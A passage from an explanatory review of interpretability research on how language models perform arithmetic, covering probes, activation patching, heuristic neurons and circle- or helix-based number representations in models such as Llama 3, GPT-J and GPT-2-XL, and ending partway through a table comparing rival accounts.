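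Even when a step exists, the network may spread it over many neurons, several layers or more than one token position. Kumar and colleagues' probes typically needed nine directions for one quantity. When a step is spread out, changing it at one layer and position may have little effect, because the original information remains elsewhere in the network.

A probe may also read a quantity that the model never uses. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton trained carry probes on the fine-tuned and final versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. At the end of the prompt, the probes correctly identified the carry into a column 71.1% of the time for the fine-tuned version and 73.8% for the final version, compared with 57.3% for always giving the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the written working, the figures were only 57.2% and 60.8%.

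Dalton then tried to reverse the carry in problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Another method, which learned which part of the activations to swap between two problems, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases for the fine-tuned version and 12.5% for the final one. Copying all the activations for a short stretch of text, at one layer, never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

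The model may still use the carry despite these failures. Dalton may have changed the wrong layers or positions, or the model may represent the carry in a way that no single direction captures. The probe's accuracy was just over 70%, so it may also have found something that only correlates with the carry, such as large digits in the column to the right.

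## Intervening on the network: the case for many simple rules

Researchers can find out which parts of a network an answer depends on by changing parts of it while it runs. Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) did this with four language models. They concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", rather than by following an algorithm or recalling stored answers.

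### Activation patching on 226 − 68

Activation patching uses two prompts and three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-specialists. For the prompt "226 - 68 =", the steps are:

1. Run the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", which it answers with 38, and save its activations.
2. Run it on "226 - 68 =" and note the probabilities of 158, the correct answer, and of 38.
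3. Run it on "226 - 68 =" again, but replace the output of one component with the output saved from "21 + 17 =". The later layers work with the replaced output. Note both probabilities again.

The component might be the MLP layer halfway through the network, at the "=" sign. If patching it makes 158 much less probable or 38 much more probable, this layer carries information that distinguishes the two problems. If nothing changes, either the answer doesn't depend on the layer or other components carry the same information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the method.

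Nikankin and colleagues measure the effect of a replacement as

E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose 158 falls from 80% to 40% and 38 rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The first fraction is then 2 and the second is 1, so E is 1.5. Because the formula uses relative changes, a rise in 38 from 0.01% to 1% would add 49.5 to the effect, even if the model still answered 158. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the choice of measure can change what a patching experiment finds. In this case it made little difference, since the same components came out as most important when Nikankin and colleagues used the model's raw scores instead of probabilities.

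Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, either zero or the component's average over many prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that zero is an arbitrary value and may put the network into a state it never normally reaches, while an average removes only the information that varies between prompts. If all the prompts are arithmetic problems, the average activation may still indicate that a number should come next, but it contains no information about 226 or 68.

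### Where in the network the answer appears

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) was the first paper to map where arithmetic happens in a language model. It applied activation patching to questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The components that mattered most were the first MLP layer at the operands and, at the last token, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. This suggests that attention moves the operands to the end of the prompt, where later MLP layers produce the result.

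Ordinary prompt pairs usually differ in both the operands and the result, so patching between them can't show which of the two a layer carries. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also used pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, patching a layer that carries the operands should still have a large effect, while patching one that carries only the result should have almost none. The MLP layers in the second half of GPT-J, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers (on a logarithmic scale) for ordinary pairs, but 4.4% for pairs with the same result.

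These layers also mattered much less when the model only had to copy a number from the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact such as which country Paris is the capital of (4.2%). So they do more in arithmetic than just write a number, but the experiment doesn't show how they get the result.

### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts contained only two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and "=". They used only problems that the model answered correctly, with 100 per operator to find the important components and another 100 to test them.

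The map for Llama 3 8B looks much like the one for GPT-J. Only 6 of the model's 1,024 attention heads were necessary for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads were important for every operator. One copies the first number to the "=" position, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The circuit did just as well when the researchers blocked earlier exchanges of information between these positions. The heads that copy the two numbers are in layers 15 and 16, and a linear probe could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 onwards. The model therefore seems to combine the numbers only in the second half of its 32 layers.

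To check that these components were enough, they set everything outside the circuit to its average and measured circuit faithfulness:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. We write NL(M) for its value in the full model, NL(c) for its value when only the circuit c is intact, and NL(∅) for its value when every component is set to its average. NL(M) is always 1 because the full model gives the correct answer the highest score in every test problem. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96.

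A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of problems right. Suppose the correct answer is 158, and the circuit gives it a score of 19 but gives 168 a score of 20. The circuit would answer 168, but NL(c) would be 0.95. If NL(∅) were 0.5, faithfulness would be 0.90. The circuit that scored 0.96 included all the MLP layers in full, so its score tests only the choice of attention heads. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of circuits for other tasks depends strongly on seemingly minor details of the ablation.

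Nikankin and colleagues then narrowed down the MLP layers. They patched one neuron at a time in the second half of the network and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5% of the total. Faithfulness remained high when they set the other neurons in these layers to their average values.

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude through learned features because single neurons are hard to interpret. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of features. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. The result concerns grammar, but it makes studying neurons in a closely related model easier to defend.

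### How many neurons the operators share

Nikankin and colleagues looked for each operator's important neurons separately, and report that roughly 45% of them are unique to that operator. Their overlap figures suggest that the share is at most about 30%. For each pair of operators, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them, which gave 54% on average. Each set has 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers), so two sets with this overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set. The 45% figure seems to come from subtracting 54% from 100%.

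Two random selections of 200 neurons per layer would share only 1% or 2%, so the operators share far more neurons than expected by chance. They could still calculate differently, because a neuron adds the same vector whenever it switches on. One that raises the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180 would be useful for 226 − 68, 90 + 68 and 2 × 79, which all equal 158.

### Neurons that follow simple rules

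To find out what the important neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation for all pairs of operands. They also checked which numbers its output vector favours. Many neurons had a pattern that a person can recognise:

| Operation | When the neuron is active | Numbers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | The result is between 150 and 180 | Numbers in this range |
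| Subtraction | The result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Subtraction | The operands are equal | 0 |
| Multiplication | A factor is divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
| Addition | The tens digit of the result is 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Addition | An operand is below about 100 | No clear pattern |

Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics. A neuron that responds to only one operand, like the one in the last row, often doesn't favour particular answers. It may instead provide information for neurons in later layers.

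Several such rules can single out an answer that none of them could identify alone. As an invented example, suppose a model is calculating 226 − 68 and four neurons each add one point to certain numbers: the first to numbers between 150 and 180, the second to even numbers, the third to numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and the fourth to numbers with 5 as the tens digit. Only 158 gets four points, while 168, 156, 153 and 258 get three each. The model would answer 158 without borrowing or working through the columns.

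The researchers drew up a list of rule types from the activation patterns, then used a program to match neurons to rules. A rule can concern a range of numbers, a remainder, a pattern of digits, a pair of equal operands or, for division, a small set of unrelated results. If k problems satisfy a rule, the program finds the k problems for which the neuron is most active and calculates the share that satisfy the rule. For rules about the result, it first multiplies each activation by how much the neuron's vector favours the correct answer. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron counts as matching the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one rule.

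The threshold is strict for some rules and lenient for others. Few problems have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score close to zero on it. But half of all problems have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule, not far below the threshold. Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule, since the remainder rules alone include 83 combinations of a divisor and a remainder. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating the number of wrong matches by eye. Running the program on unimportant neurons as well would give a baseline for the number of matches.

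### Removing the rules

The matches describe when neurons are active, so Nikankin and colleagues used two ablation experiments to test whether the neurons matter for the answers.

In one experiment, they removed all the neurons that follow a certain rule by setting their activations to zero. They then tested the model on 100 problems that satisfy the rule and 100 that don't. If the rule is "the first operand is even", 226 − 68 satisfies it and 227 − 68 doesn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that satisfied the rule, and by less on the others.

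So the model still solved about two thirds of the problems without the neurons for a rule that applied to them. Nikankin and colleagues give two explanations. Some neurons respond to only some of the problems that satisfy their rule, so removing them doesn't affect the others. Several other rules also favour the correct answer to each problem, and the neurons for those rules remain.

The other experiment removed several rules at once. For each problem, the researchers listed the rules that its operands and correct result satisfy, then removed the neurons that best fit those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to rules that the problem doesn't satisfy. The effect appeared in both sizes of Llama 3.

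This is good evidence that the neurons help produce the answer, but weaker evidence that they calculate it. The researchers used the correct result to choose which neurons to remove, and many of those neurons directly raise that result's score. Removing them should therefore lower accuracy however the model found the result. For example, neurons in layers 16 to 20 might work out 158 by some systematic method, and later neurons might only turn it into scores for the possible answers. A neuron in layer 24 that favours 150 to 180 would still look like a rule, and removing it would still lower accuracy. Ruling this out would require tracing how the neuron gets the information that the result lies in this range.

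A circuit should also pass the reverse test, which Arora and colleagues call completeness. When only the circuit is removed, the rest of the network should do no better than if everything had been removed. Naganna and colleagues found that many important neurons are the same for symbols, words and code, and they ran a test of this kind on three Llama 3 models. Removing these shared neurons quickly lowered performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The late neurons are therefore necessary, at least when the rest of the model is left unchanged.

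### Why the model gets some problems wrong

Llama 3 8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications correctly in this format. Nikankin and colleagues considered two reasons why a combination of rules might fail. Too few rules might apply to a problem, or the neurons for those rules might not boost the correct answer enough.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of rules doesn't explain the errors. In total, the matching neurons contributed slightly more to the correct answer's score on the problems the model got right. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that weak support for the correct answer is the main cause of errors.

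We can't conclude much from a slight difference between two groups of 50. The measure also leaves out the competing answers. The model writes 168 instead of 158 for 226 − 68 when 168 gets the higher score, and the neurons that match the problem may have raised both scores. The two groups might also contain different proportions of each operation, which could affect the number of matching neurons.

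A better test would be to add up the contributions of all the heuristic neurons to every possible answer and see whether the totals predict the model's wrong answers exactly. Brown and VanLehn required the same exact prediction from a bug in a pupil's procedure. This should be easier to check in a network, where all the contributions are available.

### How the rules develop during training

During training, a model might learn one way of calculating and later replace it with another. To check for this, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest one that did reasonably well at arithmetic, to step 143,000.

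The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually during training. At each stage, neurons that already followed the same rule as in the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem lowered accuracy almost to zero at every stage, while removing randomly chosen important neurons lowered it much less. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues say that this makes another, algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

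But Pythia is a poor test of whether a capable model uses an algorithm. Even after training, it got only 30% of additions, 4% of subtractions and 27% of multiplications right. It got 75% of divisions right, but the answer to about half of the division problems is 0, because they ask only for the whole-number part of the result. Llama 3 may have learned a reliable way to add even if Pythia never did. The study also doesn't cover the first 23,000 training steps.

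### Neither an algorithm nor memorised answers

Nikankin and colleagues place the models somewhere between memorising answers and running an algorithm. They reject memorised answers because each neuron responds to a whole class of problems. There are about 90,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 and only 3,200 important neurons per operator, so the network can't have a separate neuron for each pair. In their view, the network has memorised rules instead. They reject an algorithm because the neurons follow many unrelated rules, in no particular order, and because combining these rules sometimes gives a wrong answer where a correct algorithm would not.

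The case against memorised answers is the stronger of the two, although a few neurons may still work together to store individual answers. The case against an algorithm depends on several choices in the study:

- People defined the rule types, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. If the network uses a pattern that nobody thought of, the program can't find it, or may match it to a familiar rule that happens to overlap with it. The remaining 9% of neurons also affect the answers, but have no pattern that the researchers could identify.
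- The researchers chose the important neurons using only problems that the model answered correctly. This reduces noise, but neurons that mainly cause errors may be missing from the circuit.
- Every number was a single token. Llama 3 never had to write the digits of 158 separately, so it had less reason to work through them one by one. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with one token per digit might calculate differently.

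Other interpretations of the same neurons are possible, even within this study's range of numbers. Baeumel and colleagues, for instance, suggest that these neurons belong to separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

### Can simple rules add up to an algorithm?

Rules can form an algorithm without being applied in a fixed order. The Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory, shows why. The number 158 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, 4 when divided by 11, and 2 when divided by 13. No other whole number from 0 to 1,000 has these three remainders. If 158 is the answer to 226 − 68, each remainder can be found from the operands without first finding 158. For example, when divided by 7, 226 leaves 2 and 68 leaves 5. Since 2 − 5 is −3, one adds 7 to get 4.

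A network could use this method with 31 neurons (7 + 11 + 13), one for each possible remainder after division by 7, 11 or 13. Each neuron would switch on when the result has its remainder and raise the scores of all numbers with that remainder. Three neurons would be active for any subtraction, and only the correct answer would get support from all three. The network would get every result from 0 to 1,000 right. Yet the matching program would classify all 31 as heuristic neurons, because its list of rules includes remainders after division by these three numbers.

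Some real networks work in a similar way. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums start again from 0 at some number n, as the hours on a clock do. Neurons in the first layer responded to sets of numbers, often roughly evenly spaced, that included the correct answer. Together, the neurons narrowed the possibilities down to that answer. McCracken and colleagues argue that the seemingly different procedures earlier researchers found in such networks are all versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The number of different spacings this algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of n.

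These networks were trained only on this task, so the result doesn't show that Llama 3 uses the same algorithm. Llama's rules also look less systematic. They mix ranges, digit patterns and remainders, and some neurons fail to respond when their rule applies. An accuracy of 84% on multiplication is hard to reconcile with a reliable algorithm, but 97% on addition could come from a systematic method with some noise. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that individual neurons follow simple rules than that the model has no algorithm.

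The wrong answers after an ablation could help decide between these possibilities, but Nikankin and colleagues report only how often the model was right. If the rules work together as in the example with 31 neurons, removing the ones for division by 13 should produce answers that are off by a multiple of 77, because only those answers keep the correct remainders for 7 and 11. For 226 − 68, the model might then answer 81 or 235 instead of 158. If the rules are a looser collection, removing those for the last digit should give answers close to 158, and removing those for size should give answers that still end in 8 but may be far too large or too small.

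## Adding numbers as positions on circles

The 31 neurons in the last example represent a result as a set of remainders, and a remainder works like a position on a circle. Counting up from 0 around a circle with ten places puts 4, 14 and 24 in the same place. Several studies have found circles like this in the activations of language models, and some conclude that the models add numbers the way one adds angles.

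### 6 + 8 on four circles

On a circle of period T, the number n lies at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Each step of 1 is a turn of 360/T degrees, so T steps make a full circle. Researchers call the directions in activation space that hold such positions Fourier features, after the mathematician Joseph Fourier, whose method breaks a pattern down into waves of different periods. The usual periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a May 2026 post from a company that studies how neural networks work internally, gives 17 as an example. It lies at place 1 on the circle of period 2, at place 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10, and at 17 on the circle of period 100. (Levy and Geva's circles are different, because each decimal digit has its own.)

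To add 6 and 8, one adds their angles on each circle separately:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° after a full turn | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The result is even, ends in 4 and is at position 14 on the largest circle, which has period 100. No step carries a 1. The extra ten is a full turn on the circle of period 10, so it doesn't change the position there, and the position on the circle of period 100 already includes it.

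Each number from 0 to 99 has its own position on the largest circle, so that circle alone could be enough to tell them apart. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 14 into 15. On the circle of period 2, 14 and 15 are on opposite sides. Goodfire suggests that this is why there are smaller circles too, but regards the question as open. The numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on all four circles. To tell them apart, a model needs something else, such as a line along which larger numbers lie further out.

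A network can't add two angles just by adding the two points. On the circle of period 10, adding the arrows that point to 6 and 8 gives an arrow halfway between them, which points to 7. The correct position comes from two trigonometric identities, in which a and b are the angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b  
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 216° and 288°, the first formula gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of 144°, the position of 4. The network therefore has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, or use some substitute for that multiplication.

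### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, meaning that sums start again from 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

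By then it placed each number on five circles. Its attention and MLP layers combined the positions of the two operands into the position of their sum. The last step gave every possible answer c a score on each circle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here a and b are the numbers being added, and w is the angle of one step on that circle. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. A weighted sum of these scores over the five circles explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the frequencies of these five circles reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies improved it slightly. Later researchers named this method the Clock algorithm and also found small networks that fit a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

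The same kind of scoring makes a prediction about errors in ordinary addition. Suppose a model computes 6 + 8 on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 and gives each circle equal weight:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 or 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 4 or 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

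If the line rules out 114, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 4 and 24. A model that scored answers this way would be off by 10 more often than by 1.

### Errors in multiples of ten

Many language models make addition errors that are multiples of ten. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested five models on sums of numbers up to 260. The error was a multiple of ten in 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73% of Phi-2's, 87% of PaLM-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. These models are old, and the two from OpenAI may have made very few errors on sums this small. A lost carry, or a poor estimate combined with the right last digit, could also produce such errors.

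Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on addition until it was 99.7% accurate. They then translated each layer's output into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, some layers raised the scores of all the numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all the numbers with a certain remainder. One MLP layer, for example, raised the scores of the even numbers, which have remainder 0 when divided by 2. When the scores are written as sums of waves, the waves with long periods give the answer's rough size and those with short periods give its remainders.

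They then filtered out the waves with periods above or below about 10 and measured the model's accuracy, in per cent:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short periods | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The MLP layers supplied most of the information about size, and attention most of the information about remainders. The wrong answers also fit this division. Without the long waves from the MLP layers, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves from attention, it was off by less than 6. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations lack this kind of evidence. But the filters act on the scores that each component gives to possible answers, so they show how GPT-2-XL assembles an answer, not how it first finds the sum's remainders.

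The short waves seem to come from training on ordinary text rather than from training on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it reached 94.4% accuracy and had no short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five attempts when it started with the number vectors of a model already trained on text.

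### Waves without usable remainders

A periodic pattern alone is weak evidence that a model can use remainders. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every model examined, including simple word vectors that predate large language models. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

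Fu and colleagues trained several networks of the same size on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored no better than chance. A peak means that the average vector for numbers ending in 4 differs from the average for numbers ending in 5. If the individual vectors vary enough in the same directions, the two groups still overlap and no linear probe can separate them. They prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work.

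### The helix in three language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested whether language models calculate with these circles. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 6.9B 77.2%. They examined GPT-J most closely because its MLP layers have a simpler design.

In GPT-J, the numbers from 0 to 99 varied along a line as well as around circles. A point that moves steadily along a line while it goes round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described the residual stream at a number a as

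helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The bracket contains nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle. C is a table of weights, fitted to the model's activations, that turns these quantities into a full activation vector. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data, and the researchers chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

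They tested the helix by activation patching. While the model worked on one sum, they replaced the activation at the first number with a helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. They compared the helix with four alternatives:

- the real activation for the new number, copied in full
- the nine directions along which the activations vary most (principal components), which assume no particular shape
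- the circles without the line
- a polynomial with nine terms

The table shows the largest rise at any layer, for addition and five other tasks, as a percentage of the largest rise from the full activation:

| Task | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| a divided by 5, whole part only | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
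| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full activation, more than the same number of principal components had. It also worked for numbers left out when fitting C, but had no effect when the researchers first shuffled the order of the numbers. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J reads the operands of a sum in roughly this form.

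The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The gap is largest for multiplication, where the helix achieves 66% of the full effect. In the equation, x equals a, so GPT-J only has to repeat a number from the prompt. The helix must therefore leave out something about how the model stores or passes on a number.

### From two helices to one

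Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four stages. The model represents each operand as a helix, attention heads copy both helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching only 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly copy the operands, and most of these are in layers 9 to 14. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, write the sum's helix directly into the answer scores, and the other four do some of both. For the MLP layers, the researchers separated each layer's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later layers. Layers 14 to 18 worked mostly through later layers, and a helix for a + b fit their output increasingly well. From layer 19 onwards, the direct effect grew. The MLP layers contribute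 more to the addition here than in Zhou and colleagues' account, but the two studies used different models, and Zhou and colleagues' model, GPT-2-XL, had extra training on addition.

The researchers also selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total. The model still solved 80% of the problems when all the other neurons were set to their average values. The researchers then described the input to each selected neuron with a formula made up of lines and waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values kept about 75% of the performance. The terms for a and b dominated in the earlier layers and those for a + b dominated in the later layers, as expected from the four stages.

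But the formula already contains a + b, so a good fit can't show how the network gets a + b from a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities, but acknowledge that they could not isolate this step. Their evidence shows that the network represents both the operands and the sum as helices, but more than one calculation could produce the sum's helix from those of the operands.

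The account is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix for the sum fit its last-token activations less closely, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses other methods too. Every number in the study was a single token, so a model that reads numbers one digit at a time would need further steps to combine the digits.

### Why GPT-J is often wrong by ten

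When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Lost carries do not seem to explain the low answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more, which require a carry, were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others. They suggest that the errors arise when GPT-J reads the answer from the helix. Its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why the low answers are more common.

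A simpler method would be to store each number as a point on a line and add the distances. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number vectors. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but adding along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Small errors on a line are enough to turn one number into its neighbour, and the circles may protect against this.

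### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) returned to Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the paper behind Goodfire's post. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and concluded that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months on a circle of their own, with twelve places, so Llama could instead have answered by moving six places round that circle.

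For each task, they searched for 8 to 16 directions that held one quantity, such as the starting month, so that copying only the values along these directions from another prompt changed the answer as predicted. For months, weekdays and hours, swapping either input separately just before the MLP in layer 18 worked 93% to 99% of the time. Just after the MLP, they could swap the result but could no longer cleanly swap the inputs, so this MLP seems to do much of the adding. For plain sums, swapping an input worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

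The most telling experiment copied results between tasks. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied the result of a month question into a plain sum, Llama answered 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases and never named a month. The sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers after copying, which would not happen if Llama had stored them on a circle with twelve places. Extra answers such as 114 would also be expected from circles with periods of up to 100.

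Llama correctly answered every question about months when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. Many of these errors came after the addition. For questions Llama got wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October, copying still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

### 28 neurons and the steering test

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the work in this MLP to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. They measured accuracy, in per cent, with only these neurons active in the MLP of layer 18, and with only these neurons set to zero:

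| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |

The other layers were intact throughout, so the 28 neurons don't do the addition alone. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle for its period, and together the arrows in a group point to the sum's position on that circle. Setting only the two neurons of period 2 to zero shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if those neurons separate odd from even.

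These neurons may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLP layers multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one reading depended mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add, which gives the kind of product the trigonometric identities need. For plain sums, though, both readings depended on both numbers, so the paper doesn't show that Llama uses the identities there.

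Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer by training probes to find them in plain sums, then using the probes to change the activations in the other tasks. For "What month is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the position on every circle to 6 should change the answer to June. The answers shifted to the intended month when averaged over all the questions.

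However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire notes this in the post and calls the account compelling but incomplete. At that strength, the change may put the network into a state it never normally reaches. The experiment shows that these directions can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they control it at their usual size. Results also varied from question to question, and steering largely failed for "three months after January".

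The weekdays fit least well. Copying between tasks worked best with Monday numbered 5, but steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Training the circles directly

If Llama calculates with these circles, making them more regular should make it more accurate. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried this on 1,074 questions about months, with sums of up to 96. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to place the two inputs at evenly spaced points on their circles in layer 18, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% they got by training on the correct answers.

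But when they copied the improved circles into the original model, it got only 37.3% right, and copying random directions had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most during training recovered most of the improvement. So the training must have changed something outside the circles that also affects the answer. This fits the earlier finding that Llama often adds correctly and then picks the wrong month, since more regular circles for the inputs would not fix that later step.

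## When rival accounts fit the same model

Researchers have explained addition in Llama 3 models as a collection of simple rules, as movement around circles, and as separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. These accounts might contradict one another, describe one mechanism in different terms, or each be right about different problems. The problems certainly differed:

| Account | Models studied include | Numbers | Restrictions |
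|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Llama 3 8B, GPT-J | 0 to 300 | Only problems the model got right |
| Circles | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-J | 0 to 100 | Each number a single token |
| Digit circuits | Llama 3 8B | 100 to 999 | No carries in the main tests |

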